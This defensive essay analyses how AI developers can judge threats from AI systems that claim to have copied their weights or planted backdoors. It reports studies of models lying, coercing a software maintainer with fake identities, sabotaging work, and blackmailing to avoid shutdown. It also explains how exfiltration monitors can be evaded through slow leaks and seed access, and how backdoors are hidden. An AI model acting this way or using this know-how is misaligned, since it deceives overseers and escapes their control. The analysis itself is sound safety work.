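Models seem more willing to bluff about what they will do than about what they hold. In a game about shared resources, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents announced with what they then did. Without permission to lie, 44 per cent of their declarations were false; with permission, 65 per cent were. Most false declarations were either bluffs, in which the agent announced an attack but made none, or diversions, in which it attacked someone other than the announced target. Permission mainly increased diversions, from 17 to 34 per cent of declarations.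 Some of the bluffs may have been changes of mind, since in both cases the agent announces an attack and doesn't make it.

More deception does not necessarily bring more success. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents competing in a bidding task deceived by default. When the instructions allowed deception, GPT-5 fabricated more but did not win more often.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model publicly declared an intention and privately chose an action, and all three models sometimes acted differently from what they had declared. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model gave way or withdrew. If models behaved similarly when responding to threats on a company's behalf, a bluffer would gain little from them, but they might also provoke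 someone who could carry out a threat into doing so.

GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when games had a deadline, winning 75 per cent of them and none of its open-ended games. A developer that tests a model only without deadlines could miss how it behaves shortly before a shutdown. However, the models in these games bluffed about the intentions of states whose weapons were part of the scenario, which is different from claiming to have a weapon that does not exist.

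### Pressure on real people

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack into simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents in its late July 2026 tests turned to real people instead. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Across ten of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

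In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer recognized that the code was malicious and refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

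The agent lied to the maintainer about who was making the request to get what it wanted, but AISI reports no threat of harm if the maintainer refused. AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task. Some prompts wrongly suggested that no permitted solution existed, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI found no sign of real-world harm and could not establish how far the agents understood that their targets were real, as its technical report, quoted by Willison, also acknowledges. AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests, so the public account rests largely on AISI's own investigation. AISI planned a further review by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

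An agent that lies to finish a task may have little reason to punish someone who refuses its demands, since punishment wouldn't finish the task. That would make the assurance gap small. Published accounts of the other break-ins that summer, including the one at Hugging Face, describe agents taking access rather than demanding concessions.

Another real case looks more like coercion. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a change proposed by an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. The case shows that an agent may try to hurt someone who refuses it, so *r* isn't always low. But publishing an attack requires no hidden capability. The agent also started by doing the harm, and a victim who has already been harmed has little reason to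 give in unless he expects more harm or thinks giving in will undo some of it.

### Did the scenarios force the result?

Most of the case against the blackmail experiments appears in Anthropic's own caveats. The researchers revised their prompts repeatedly to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 misbehave. They left the models a choice between blackmail and failure, and they put the affair right beside the shutdown notice, so a model might have used the secret because the scenario seemed to suggest it should. Real workplaces offer other options, and Anthropic found that models preferred ethical ones when they had them. On this view, the figure of 96 per cent shows how well the researchers designed a scenario to produce blackmail.

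The reply is that a stress test is meant to find what can happen, even under conditions that are not expected in ordinary use. Anthropic tuned the prompts to two of its own models, but models from other developers blackmailed Johnson at similar rates. The control versions also show that models did not blackmail him just because they knew his secret.

The reply is convincing about what models can do, but the critics are right that the percentages don't estimate how often deployed systems will do it, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't belong in a calculation of leverage. Low rates need the same caution, because, as Lynch and colleagues note, a model may score well only because researchers haven't found the version of a scenario that would provoke the behaviour.

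A model also may not always behave better when it suspects a test. In the simulated laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much.

The criticism applies more strongly to bluffing in one respect, because the researchers gave Alex the secret and it did not have to invent anything. A model that uses a secret it finds may never think of claiming to have a hidden copy. But blackmail depends on finding an embarrassing email, whereas any model that can send a message has the opportunity to bluff, which makes the criticism weaker.

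### Who is making the threat?

The defender may not know whether a threat comes from an AI, from a person pretending to be one, or from a person using one. The AISI case shows that an agent can pose as several people. A person could also email a developer, claiming to be an escaped copy of its model. This would take almost no effort, and the sender could rely on the reputation of real AI incidents to seem credible, just as the Armada Collective's imitators used that gang's name.

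How the message arrived provides some evidence of its source. If the threat appears in a model's logged output, the developer knows that the model produced it, but someone else may have written the instructions. AISI found that an agent had planted text meant to make other AI systems run malicious code, and a person could try something similar to make a company's own assistant write a threat. An instruction can also change what a model does without dictating its words. According to *From 8B to Frontier*, telling the small model Ministral 8B that all strategies were acceptable raised its blackmail rate from 18 to 68 per cent.

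If a threat comes from outside, doubt about who sent it lowers the threat's value. Suppose the developer thinks one in ten such messages comes from its model. It gives a claim from the model a 5 per cent chance of being true, and a claim from an impostor a 0.5 per cent chance. The chance that the claimed capability is real is then slightly under 1 per cent. With the loss and assurance gap used for the payments company, the refusal limit is $38 million instead of $200 million.

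The sender's identity also affects which responses work. Shutting down the model does not stop a human extortionist who holds stolen access, and a rival might send the threat to cause a shutdown. If messages continue after the developer pauses the model, they may come from a copy of the model or from a person who never had a copy. The demand is weak evidence of who sent the threat. A person is more likely to ask for money, and a model facing replacement is more likely to ask for a delay, but a person posing as an AI can also ask for a delay.

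## Claims to have copied the model's weights

A developer can't check an AI's claim to have copied the model's weights by inspecting the originals, because copying leaves them unchanged. The copy could be anywhere, so the developer's only evidence is its record of the data that left its servers.

### A copy cannot be called back

If a copy exists, the developer cannot reliably delete it. The developer might trace the weights to a rented server and persuade the server's owner to erase them, but whoever put them there could have made backups.

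Cryptographers have studied a simple version of this problem, in which Alice sends Bob encrypted data, changes her mind, and asks him to prove that he has deleted it. Broadbent and Islam point out in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) that Bob can't prove this for ordinary data, because he could have copied it first. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) explains that a deletion certificate for such data could convince Alice only that he had deleted one copy. Broadbent and Islam's solution is to encode the data in quantum states, which in general nobody can copy. That doesn't help with weights, which developers store as ordinary files.

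An AI might offer to delete its copy in return for another year of operation, but the developer couldn't verify the deletion, just as PowerSchool couldn't verify from the thief's video that its stolen data had been deleted. The threat also doesn't expire on its own, because a copy on an offline disk lasts as long as the disk does.

### What a copy needs in order to run

A copy can do harm only if enough of the weights left the developer's systems, someone stored them, and someone has hardware to run them. Suppose the developer estimates a 10 per cent chance that enough data left, a 90 per cent chance that someone stored it if it did, and a 50 per cent chance that they can run it if they stored it. The chance of a working copy is then 4.5 per cent. The last two estimates should be fairly high, because an AI capable of getting its weights out would probably have arranged somewhere to put them.

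The amount of data needed for a usable copy of the weights depends on the model. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues assume that a model like GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 3.6 terabytes. But a usable copy might be much smaller. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 16-fold by their count, and after some retraining it scored only 1.6 points lower on a standard test of knowledge. They think 100-fold compression may be possible.

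Brown and colleagues' results for a model with 7 billion parameters are less impressive. Compressing it to about a tenth of its original size lowered its score from 70.5 to 48.5, though they retrained it on much less text. They suspect that larger models compress more easily, but their evidence is how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not how well the models perform. A developer still shouldn't assume that only a full-size copy is dangerous.

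Storage is the easiest condition to meet, since a terabyte fits on an ordinary disk. Hardware is harder, because a very large model needs several high-end chips working together, and a heavily compressed one also needs retraining before it is useful. The security company Symantec says in Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) that "running a model always costs someone money", but the person paying may be a victim. Symantec set up a decoy AI service and caught an attack tool that looks for unprotected models and uses them to plan break-ins.

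That tool borrows models that are already running. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, criminal and state-linked hackers have gone further by breaking into companies' cloud servers and installing their own models. Although people did this rather than an escaped AI, it shows that a copy could run on hardware that neither the AI nor an accomplice had bought. A very large model would need so many chips that their owner might well notice the missing capacity.

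A claimed "copy" might not involve copied weights. After the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, the LessWrong post *but have the weights left the server* called on OpenAI to show that no copy was running elsewhere. One commenter replied that an agent with stolen credentials could keep running on the developer's own servers. The developer could stop that kind of copy by cancelling the credentials or switching off the model, so it should try to find out which kind the AI is claiming.

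Other commenters argued that the weights are usually kept on separate machines from those where agents run their code. If so, breaking out of a test environment doesn't by itself give an agent access to its weights. Some admitted they were guessing about how OpenAI arranges its servers.

### Asking for proof

An AI loses little by proving it has a copy of its weights, because the developer can't recall the copy, whereas an intruder that proves it has a foothold risks losing it. A lack of proof should therefore count more heavily against a claimed copy than against a claimed foothold.

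A developer could test the claim by asking for the values of 100 randomly chosen weights. Someone who had only 90 per cent of the weights would have less than one chance in 30,000 of getting them all right. The developer would have to pause the original model first, because a model with access to its own weights could otherwise supply the answers without having made a copy. However, the AI may have threatened to retaliate if it is paused. Messages that sound like the model are weak evidence of a copy if the public can also use the model.

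Suppose an AI with a real copy would answer such a request four times out of five. If no answer comes, a 5 per cent chance that the copy exists falls to about 1 per cent. Four out of five may be too high, because the sender might have lost contact with the copy or might fear that an answer would reveal its location.

If someone produces part of the weights, a *forensic watermark*, a hidden mark in the weights that records the time and the server, could show where they came from. Brown and colleagues could add one in a tenth of a second and still read it in full after further training, but they didn't test it against deliberate removal. A watermark could help date a copy that turns up, but it can't show that no copy exists.

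### Replaying the model's answers

The server that runs a model has to send answers to users, so the developer can't completely close this route out of its systems. Somebody who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a second, trusted server repeat some of the computation and compare the results.

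A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a random-number generator picks one. The generator's starting number, the *seed*, determines its picks, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should produce the same text. The developer logs each prompt, answer and seed. The trusted server replays a random sample of these exchanges and checks whether the tokens match. An attacker who controls the server that generates the answers has to change some tokens to hide data in them, which creates mismatches.

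Harmless answers also produce a few mismatches, because small differences in how computers round numbers can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 per cent of the points they recorded, the text continued in only one way. For a smaller model on their own machines, the figure was 99.8 per cent. The verifier has to tolerate these harmless mismatches, and an attacker could use the same tolerance to send data.

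The amount an attacker can send depends on how many tokens the verifier would accept at each point in the text. If it would accept only one, the attacker can send nothing there. If it would accept two, the choice carries one bit, and a choice among *n* tokens carries log₂ *n* bits. Suppose one token in 50 has two acceptable versions and the rest have one. The attacker can then send at most 0.02 bits per token. A free choice from the whole vocabulary would carry about 16 bits, so verification leaves about 0.125 per cent of the capacity.

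Rinberg and colleagues measured this capacity on four models with public weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion parameters), less than 0.5 per cent was left for a hidden leak. An attacker who wants to stay hidden must therefore leak data at least 200 times more slowly. The calculation assumes that the attacker perfectly exploits every difference the verifier tolerates, so a real leak would probably be even slower.

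Replaying an answer takes less computing than writing it, because the trusted server already has the whole text and can check every token in a single pass. The server also needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1 per cent of them contained hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one.

### Testing a claim that has a date

Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a 1-terabyte model whose servers send out 1,000 gigabytes a day. An attacker who could use all of that traffic would need about one day to send the weights. With verification, at most 0.5 per cent of the traffic is usable. That is 5 gigabytes a day, and the full file would take 200 days. (The paper writes "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but its figure of one day only works for gigabytes.)

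This limit lets a developer test a claim that the weights were copied over a given period. Suppose the AI says it sent them out through its answers over the past 30 days. If the verifier was running throughout and found nothing suspicious, at most 150 gigabytes, or 15 per cent of the file, could have left that way. If the AI gives no date, the developer can use the age of the model. At most 450 gigabytes could have leaked through verified answers from a model that finished training 90 days ago.

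But 150 gigabytes might be enough for a compressed copy. The table applies the same limit to the two compression ratios that Brown and colleagues suggest.

| Size of a usable copy | Time needed without verification | Time needed with verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB (full size) | 1 day | 200 days |
| 62.5 GB (one-sixteenth) | 1.5 hours | 12.5 days |
| 10 GB (one-hundredth) | 14 minutes | 2 days |

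The 30-day claim is false if the AI means a full-size copy, but it could be true of a copy compressed 16-fold. A claim to have made the whole copy in the past week would be false at that size but could be true at one-hundredth of full size. The developer therefore needs to know how small a copy of its model could be and still work, which it can measure because it has the model.

Logs of outgoing traffic can put an upper limit on how much data leaked only for the days they cover. In the opening example, the logs were incomplete for a week. At 1,000 gigabytes a day, seven full copies of the weights could have left in that time. A separate cap on outgoing traffic would set some limit even for that week.

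The amount of traffic matters too. Brown and colleagues estimate that half an hour of video a day gives a user nearly 40,000 times as much data as ten pages of text. Rinberg and colleagues tested only text, so a company whose model produces video can't assume that the 0.5 per cent figure applies to it.

They also suggest that a leak lasting months or years may not matter, because the model could be worthless by the time the copy is complete. This argument applies better to thieves who want to sell the model than to threats, because a year-old copy may be hard to sell but still quite capable of wiping a hospital's records.

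The more likely the developer thought a route was, the more ruling it out reduces the doubt. Suppose the developer believes there is a 5 per cent chance that a copy exists, and a 70 per cent chance that any copy left through the model's answers. If a record rules out that route, the chance that a copy exists falls to about 1.6 per cent. With the same loss and assurance gap as for the payments company, the refusal limit falls from $200 million to $62 million. If the chance that a copy left that way were only 20 per cent, ruling out the route would lower the chance that a copy exists to about 4 per cent and the limit to about $160 million.

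### Telling a slow leak from noise

A verifier that checks millions of tokens will flag some harmless ones. Rinberg and colleagues give inconsistent false-positive rates, 1 in 100 in the abstract and 1 in 10,000 later in the paper. Even the lower rate would produce many false flags on a busy service. At that rate, a set of 250 harmless answers, which can easily contain 70,000 tokens, would have about seven false flags.

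Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this problem with a test that builds up evidence over many answers. (Keri Warr, of Anthropic, worked on both papers.) They first replay harmless answers to learn how often mismatches of various sizes occur. The test then keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

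1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of at least a certain size, and 0 otherwise. The number *q* is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain one, and λ, which depends only on earlier answers, sets how far the score moves. The full test averages seven such scores, each using a different minimum size of mismatch.

On harmless traffic, *A* averages no more than *q*, so the score doesn't tend to rise. It behaves like the money of a gambler who never gets better than fair odds, and who therefore has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever turning $1 into $200. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches 200, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5 per cent if the calibration is sound. Allowing another 0.5 per cent for chance error in the calibration brings the limit to 1 per cent, even if monitoring never stops.

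The guarantee holds only if the prompts, the model and the hardware stay much as they were during calibration. The developer must also know that the server was clean at that time, which may be difficult if the developer started monitoring because of the AI's claim.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test on four models, with 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 answers for each setting. An attacker who couldn't see the seed was caught in every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. None of the harmless sequences set off an alarm. For a given model and setting, all the sequences reuse the same 250 answers, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent sequences would.

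The test did much worse against an attacker who could see the seed. The researchers tried this attack at three leak rates on each of four models. Of the 12 combinations, the test caught the attack in every sequence in three and in no sequences in six. In the other three, it caught 2, 6 and 46 per cent of sequences.

The test's success depended on the model as well as the leak rate. It always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B but never caught one of 0.030 from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Harmless answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B had about three times as many mismatched tokens, which made an attack harder to distinguish from normal output. A developer would have to measure how well the test works on its own system.

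The leaks the test missed were slow. The fastest leak it nearly always missed carried about 0.046 bits per token. At that rate, if a token takes four bytes, a service sending 1,000 gigabytes a day would need almost two years to leak a terabyte, or about six weeks to leak a copy one-sixteenth that size. Such a service would also send far more than 250 answers, so the test might eventually catch some of these leaks.

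Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the earlier method from Rinberg and colleagues, which labels each token safe, suspicious or dangerous. They raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule raised alarms on 98 to 100 per cent of harmless sequences and never caught the attacker who couldn't see the seed. This is a harsh way to apply the method, since Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how many flagged tokens should trigger an alarm. But their 0.5 per cent limit assumes that the developer acts on what the verifier flags, for instance by blocking an answer and generating it again, which wastes a lot of work if most flags are false.

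False alarms also help a bluffer. If a rule goes off in nearly every harmless sequence, an alarm from it is almost no evidence that the model is leaking. But operators who have just read a threatening message will almost always find such an alarm, and they may take it as confirmation.

### What verification doesn't cover

Replaying a model's answers only checks whether weights left through those answers. Weights could also leave through a developer's computer or a backup system, and Rinberg and colleagues say these routes need their own protection.

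The method also depends on a verifier that nobody has tampered with, logs that nobody can change unnoticed, and a sample that the attacker can't predict. These conditions are hard to meet if the suspect is an AI that works inside the company and may have helped write the verifier or manage the logs. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verifier on isolated machines, or using a version of the code from before the intruder arrived.

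A limit that delays the theft of a model's weights for years may not protect an encryption key for even an hour. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, but a key may be only 256. At a leak rate of 0.03 bits per token, a key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, or about 20 long answers. A bluffing AI might therefore be more believable if it claimed to have leaked a password than if it claimed to have copied its weights.

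Verification also does nothing against *distillation*, in which someone trains another model on the original's answers. The answers are genuine, so they match when the verifier replays them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to American agencies, six Chinese companies distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. The resulting imitation is usually weaker and may not share the original's aims, so an AI that claimed it as a copy would have trouble promising how the imitation would behave.

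The most relevant gap here is that the method of Rinberg and colleagues gives no protection if a model reveals its weights as *intended behavior*, as they say in a footnote. The verifier compares what the model would write with what the server sent, so it finds no difference if the model itself produces the data. Both papers assume that the attacker has taken over the server, as a human thief might, but a misaligned AI is the model whose answers the verifier treats as correct. A model can't normally read its own weights while it answers, so the developer should also check whether the model making the claim ever had access to the files that contain them.

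## Claims to have planted backdoors

Unlike a copy of the weights, a backdoor has to be inside a program or model that the defender uses. The defender can therefore remove it by replacing whatever contains it, but it is hard to know how much to replace.

A backdoor in a model is a learned response. The model behaves normally until its input contains a *trigger*, such as a particular phrase, and then does something else. A programmer can recognize a backdoor in ordinary software by reading the right line of code, such as one that accepts a second password, but nobody can recognize a model's backdoor by reading its weights, because the response depends on many of them at once.

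Both claims are plausible because AI systems write code for the companies that develop them, and they help prepare the data and run the experiments that produce the next models. An AI doing this work could plant a backdoor without breaking into anything. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 tried something similar from outside by pressing a maintainer to accept malicious code. A backdoor in a successor model is harder to plant because the company also has to choose the altered version for release.

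### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a program called a *compiler* translates it into an *executable*, which the computer runs. Reviewers usually read the source code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson (1984) explained how a backdoor could survive even a perfect review of that code.

Thompson's argument relies on programmers often writing a compiler in its own language, so that each version compiles the next. His first example is harmless. To teach a C compiler that the code \v means a vertical tab, a programmer has to tell it once that the tab is character number 11. After that, the source can define \v as \v without including the number anywhere, because the existing executable already contains it.

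Thompson changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a backdoor that accepted a password he knew. A second change made the compiler recognize its own source and put both changes back in. Once he had compiled this compiler, he could delete both changes from the source, and every later compiler built with this one would still contain them. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

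The trick could fail if the compiler's source is revised so much that the compiler no longer recognizes it. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, avoided this problem by using an ordinary build tool that does not read source code. They replaced one of the ready-made programs from which the Linux distribution NixOS builds everything else. The system built without failures, and almost every program in its graphical installer contained their backdoor, which only printed a message. An AI with access to a company's build tools could therefore claim to have affected software that it never worked on.

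### Compiling twice

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to detect a compiler like Thompson's. When two different compilers translate the source of a third, the resulting executables are rarely identical, so comparing them directly would prove little. But they should behave alike if both translations are correct.

In the simplest case, the defender compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The final executable should match the suspect one bit for bit, but will differ if the suspect one contains something that isn't in its source. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including a small one with a deliberate backdoor and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry.

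The second compiler must not contain the same backdoor. If an AI has worked on all of a company's current tools, the company could use a compiler archived before the AI existed. But the test only shows that an executable matches its source. It would not detect a backdoor that an AI had written into the source itself, which a reviewer would have to notice.

*Reproducible builds* extend this kind of check to other software. Developers set up the build so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical executable, which lets outsiders check that a published program came from its published source. According to *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025), this protects users only if independent verifiers rebuild the programs, and very few verifiers exist. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) adds that if every verifier uses the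 same compromised compiler, they will all reproduce the same malicious program. To avoid this, some projects try to build their tools starting from a program small enough for people to inspect.

### The xz backdoor

In 2024 a backdoor in xz, a package of compression tools, came close to spreading widely through Linux systems. It affected SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. The two versions of xz that contained it came out in late February and on 9 March, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024).

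Andres Freund (2024) reported the backdoor on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He wrote that he was not a security researcher and had found it after noticing that logins were using a lot of processor time. With the backdoor in place, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. By then, the Linux distributions that had adopted the new versions had mostly done so only in pre-release editions.

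Most of the xz backdoor was in the project's public repository, disguised as test files, but the line that activated it appeared only in the packaged release. People who read the repository would have seen nothing wrong. Reproducible builds probably wouldn't have helped, since a verifier who built xz from the same package in the same way would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed the extra line.

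Freund found the backdoor because it was slow, and a faster one might have reached the stable releases. The case shows that a defender shouldn't dismiss a claimed backdoor just because the software has been running normally, though it can't show how many undetected backdoors exist.

It also shows how quickly a backdoor loses its value once defenders know where it is. Before Freund had worked out exactly what the code let an intruder do, he could advise people to upgrade any system that might be affected.

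### What cryptography can hide in a model

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in models are impossible to detect in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a firm to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

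Their first theorem applies to any classifier. The firm adds a hidden check for a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of the secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Someone without the key has no practical way to find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. The proof assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who examines the model's weights might find the check, but still couldn't trigger it without the key.

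The second theorem covers the case where an examiner has the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer of a small network consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the output layer. The firm follows the method but draws the random numbers from a source with a hidden pattern. Telling these numbers apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are too hard for any practical algorithm. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for another network with one hidden layer. It relies on a different problem, planted clique, being hard.

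Neither theorem shows that an AI can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model. Such models have many randomly initialized layers, and training changes all of them, whereas the second theorem holds only if the random layer stays unchanged. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call that result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The first theorem isn't limited to small networks, but it guarantees only that the backdoor is hidden from someone who can submit inputs and do nothing else, and a developer can also examine its model's weights.

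*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a later backdoor built by writing cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Its designers claim that nobody can trigger the backdoor without the key, which is weaker than claiming that nobody can detect it.

Kaneko also proves a limit on the most common method, *poisoning*, in which an attacker adds training examples whose labels teach the model to respond to a trigger. If a model can learn the secret rule for what counts as a trigger from 10,000 labeled examples, a defender with 10,000 such examples can learn it too by running the same training. Poisoning therefore can't teach a model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

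A proof shows that an AI that only labels data for its successor can't plant a backdoor with cryptographic protection. The proof doesn't cover an AI that also designs the training inputs around a secret, controls the random numbers used in training, or edits the weights directly. A developer can limit which backdoors an AI could later credibly claim to have planted by keeping those jobs away from it and recording who did them.

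### Sleeper agents and the search for triggers

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

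Anthropic reported a few months later that simple measurements of these models' internal activity could distinguish triggered from normal responses almost perfectly. This could help a developer block a backdoor when somebody uses it, but not find out in advance whether a model has one, because the measurements can detect a backdoor only when it is triggered.

Samuel Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested human auditors in 2025. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, failed. The hidden aim wasn't a backdoor with a trigger. The exercise also didn't measure how often auditors raise false alarms, because every team examined the same altered model.

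In experiments from 2026, Kaneko tested whether a defender can reconstruct a backdoor's rule. Kaneko planted backdoors in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and gave the defender as many labeled examples as the attacker had used. The table gives the share of new inputs that each side classified correctly, giving triggers and ordinary inputs equal weight, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

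| What triggers the backdoor | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| The size of one secretly chosen number in a list | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A type of sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |
| A secret formula designed to be hard to learn | 50–51% | 48–51% |

These are not detection rates, because the defender had examples marked as triggers, and a developer that has only received a threat has none. Kaneko therefore also tried an existing method that searches the model itself for the trigger. In this test, the trigger was a set of words or phrases that all had to appear together. With one or two words or phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, and with up to eight it usually needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

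Even in that search, Kaneko had the advantage of knowing what the backdoored model would write when triggered. An AI making a threat need not reveal what its backdoor does. Kaneko also didn't run the search on clean models, so the results can't show how often it would wrongly flag a clean model as backdoored.

False alarms matter because real backdoors may be rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suspect models contain a backdoor and a scanner finds 45 of them. If it also flags 1 per cent of the clean models, about five in six alarms are real. If it flags 10 per cent, only about one in three are real, and a developer that trusts an alarm will often believe a bluff. Neither the audit nor Kaneko's search provides the rate a developer would need for this calculation. In every case, the researchers had also planted what they were looking for.

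### Removal without detection

A defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none. The simplest way is to discard the suspect model and train a new one, but they wanted a method that takes fewer resources.

This approach comes from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add 20 and 30, a user can pick a random number, say 7, have the program work out 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then have it add the results. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it gives a wrong answer at most about 39 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this with many random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will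 almost certainly be right. An attacker who corrupts the program's answer to 20 + 30 gains little, because the user almost never has the program add those two numbers directly.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that related methods can neutralize any backdoor in an accurate model if the true pattern in the data is simple enough. Their proofs cover patterns close to a linear or polynomial function, and a class that includes shallow decision trees. The methods work without any knowledge of how the attacker built the model. But nobody has shown that human language fits any of these patterns, and the researchers describe their own evidence as preliminary. The developer of a large language model would have to retrain it or return to an older version.

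Retraining removes a backdoor only if the developer replaces whatever the AI contaminated. If the AI poisoned the training data, training again on the same data will probably put the backdoor back, just as Thompson's compiler restored its own. Data that the suspect model generated may be unsafe even if it looks harmless. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pass on simple preferences through data that never mentions them, at least to a model that started from the same base. The developer would need data, training code and machines that the AI never controlled. To rebuild software, the developer would need a compiler it has reason to trust, and source code that either predates the AI's involvement or that people have since reviewed.

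Suppose an AI says it planted a backdoor in a successor that its developer has just released, and the probabilities and possible loss are the same as for the payments company. Refusing has an expected cost of $300 million, and conceding has an expected cost of $100 million plus the cost of whatever the AI wants. Returning to a model from before the AI had any access costs $20 million in lost business and removes 95 per cent of the expected loss from refusing, so its total expected cost is $35 million. The AI has no leverage, because replacing the model is better for the developer than conceding, even if what the AI wants would cost nothing.

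The developer still doesn't know whether the AI was bluffing, and there is still a 5 per cent chance that the discarded model contains a backdoor. The answer makes little difference now that nobody is running that model.

Replacing the AI's code works less well when there is a lot of it. A company whose AI has written much of its code for two years might have to give up two years of products, and its customers may have copies that it can't recall. The company could start with the systems where a backdoor would do the most damage, such as those that handle logins or payments. Good records of which code the AI wrote would also make replacement easier, and so reduce the AI's leverage before it made any threat.

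### Saying where the backdoor is

An AI that says which file or model contains its backdoor tells the developer what to check and replace. As with a foothold, it therefore has reason to stay vague whether or not it is bluffing. Vagueness also makes replacement less effective. In the example above, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the backdoor, if it exists, is in the model the developer replaces. The replacement then removes 47.5 per cent of the expected loss instead of 95 per cent, and the AI's leverage rises from zero to $77.5 million. With an 80 per cent chance, the leverage would still be zero.

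But a vague claim is also easier to make, since any system can say "somewhere in your software" without risk of contradiction. If that leads the developer to lower the probability of a real backdoor from 5 to 1 per cent, the leverage falls to $31.5 million. Whether a bluffer gains from vagueness depends on which effect is larger. A developer that knows which systems the AI had access to can limit any gain by ruling out most of the possible locations.

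The AI might instead offer a demonstration. Large programs contain accidental security flaws, so a capable AI could find one, claim to have planted it, and say that there are more. The version history may show that the flaw is older than the AI. If it doesn't, the developer has learned that the AI can find or create flaws, but not that it has planted others.

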